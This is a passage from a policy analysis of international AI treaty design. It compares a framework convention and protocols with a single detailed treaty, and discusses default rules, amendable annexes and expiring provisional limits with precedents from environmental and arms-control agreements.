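| Years left when they take effect | 12 | 13 |
| Expected years of cover | 3.6 | 5.2 |

The framework does better than the single treaty unless the chance of a protocol, once the framework exists, falls below about 35 per cent. It also loses its lead if the protocol takes effect after year eleven. Under the four older frameworks, the average wait for a first specific duty was roughly eleven years.

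However, eight years is an optimistic assumption for the single treaty, because the law of the sea and chemical weapons treaties took about nineteen years on average to bring a specific duty into force. At that speed, a single AI treaty with the same chance of success would provide only 0.3 expected years of cover.

The calculation counts every year of cover equally. A year under the detailed treaty might be worth more if the treaty had stricter rules or better inspections, and the treaty would do better than the framework if that year were worth more than about 1.45 years under the protocol. But the calculation also leaves out any benefit from the framework's institutions before the protocol arrives, although shared monitoring proved valuable in dealing with European air pollution.

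When the danger arrives matters more than any of this. If it arrives in year five, neither approach will have specific rules in force. By year ten, there is a 40 per cent chance that the framework has produced a protocol and a 30 per cent chance that the single treaty is in force, so under either approach governments are more likely than not to have no specific rules.

Governments could also adopt a smaller rule sooner by opening a limited protocol together with the convention. If it had a 50 per cent chance of taking effect in year four, it would provide 0.5 × 16 = 8 expected years of cover. If the protocol were only half as protective as a full set of rules, those eight years would be worth four years of full cover, less than the 5.2 for the ordinary framework. But it would be the only one of the three options with a chance of helping in year five, and governments could still add stricter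 protocols later.

### Designs that combine early rules with later change

The hybrid convention that Villalobos and Maas recommend is one way to bring some rules into force early. Drafters could also put those rules in a first protocol opened together with the convention. Mediterranean governments did this in 1976, but they let each state choose the easier of two protocols. For AI, it would be better to name one protocol that every party must join.

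Its subject would have to be something governments could agree on quickly. Reporting serious incidents and giving public testing bodies access to the most advanced models are plausible choices. Reporting alone does little to prevent harm, but the information would help governments write later rules. A required limit on training would do more to prevent harm, but a single dispute about it could delay the whole convention, much as the unfinished annex has delayed the pandemic agreement.

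Governments could also **set deadlines for later protocols**. A target date worked for ozone, but negotiators on plastics and the pandemic annex both missed theirs. No rule took effect automatically when either deadline passed, so governments that disliked the likely result lost little by delaying.

A default rule would make delay less attractive. Under the original Montreal Protocol, the halving of CFCs would go ahead unless the parties voted to stop it. An AI convention could likewise contain a simple temporary limit that takes effect if the parties have not adopted a safety protocol after, say, three years. Opponents would then need an agreement to avoid the limit. But some governments would refuse to ratify the convention because of this rule.

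Drafters could put rules that need frequent revision in annexes that a majority can change, with a right to opt out. Israel recommends using such annexes to keep the matters most likely to change separate from the main treaty, and cites agreements on endangered species, pollution from ships and safety at sea. The 1974 convention on safety at sea has been particularly adaptable, and *Treaty amendment procedures* counts 58 amendments to it and 115 to its codes and other mandatory instruments. Technical changes to the convention normally take effect on a set date unless objections come from more than a third of the parties, or from parties with at least half of the world's merchant shipping tonnage.

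Opt-outs can leave a treaty with different rules for different countries. The Stockholm Convention on long-lasting toxic chemicals began with twelve substances, and its parties later added twenty more. According to the same survey, Australia had accepted none of the additions, India eight and China eleven. In an AI treaty, one opt-out could matter more than dozens of acceptances, because most leading developers are in a few countries. If the United States or China rejected a stricter training limit, the limit would mainly bind countries where no company is close to reaching it.

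Amending annexes may also be too slow. Scholefield and colleagues cite researchers who think governments should review computation thresholds as often as "every couple of months". The EU's AI Act lets officials make revisions without a new law each time. A treaty could similarly let a technical body move a threshold within a range that the parties had approved. A slower procedure like the one for the chemical weapons lists would remain useful for larger changes. But governments would have to trust the technical body, and advances in the technology might soon require a threshold outside any range narrow enough to reassure them.

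Finally, the parties could adopt **provisional limits that lapse unless they renew them**. One precedent is the 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to freeze their numbers of missile launchers for five years while they negotiated a fuller treaty. The new treaty was not ready when the freeze expired in 1977, and each government said it would keep to the old limits. WHO's temporary recommendations to governments in health emergencies also expire, after three months unless WHO extends them, though they are not binding.

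An expiry date makes a strict limit easier to accept when nobody is sure it is necessary, and it keeps governments from being tied to a bad rule for decades. It also forces them to look at new evidence regularly. But a government or company that dislikes the limit can wait for it to end. If renewal requires consensus, one state can end the limit for everyone, even while the danger is growing.

Majority renewal would reduce that problem. Drafters could also reverse the default, so that a limit continues until a majority votes to end it. The choice depends on whether it would be worse to keep an unnecessary rule or to lose a necessary one. Automatic expiry makes sense for a reporting duty that turns out to be useless. If a limit covers systems that might cause irreversible harm, requiring a vote to remove it would be safer, though governments would then have more reason to hesitate before accepting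 it.
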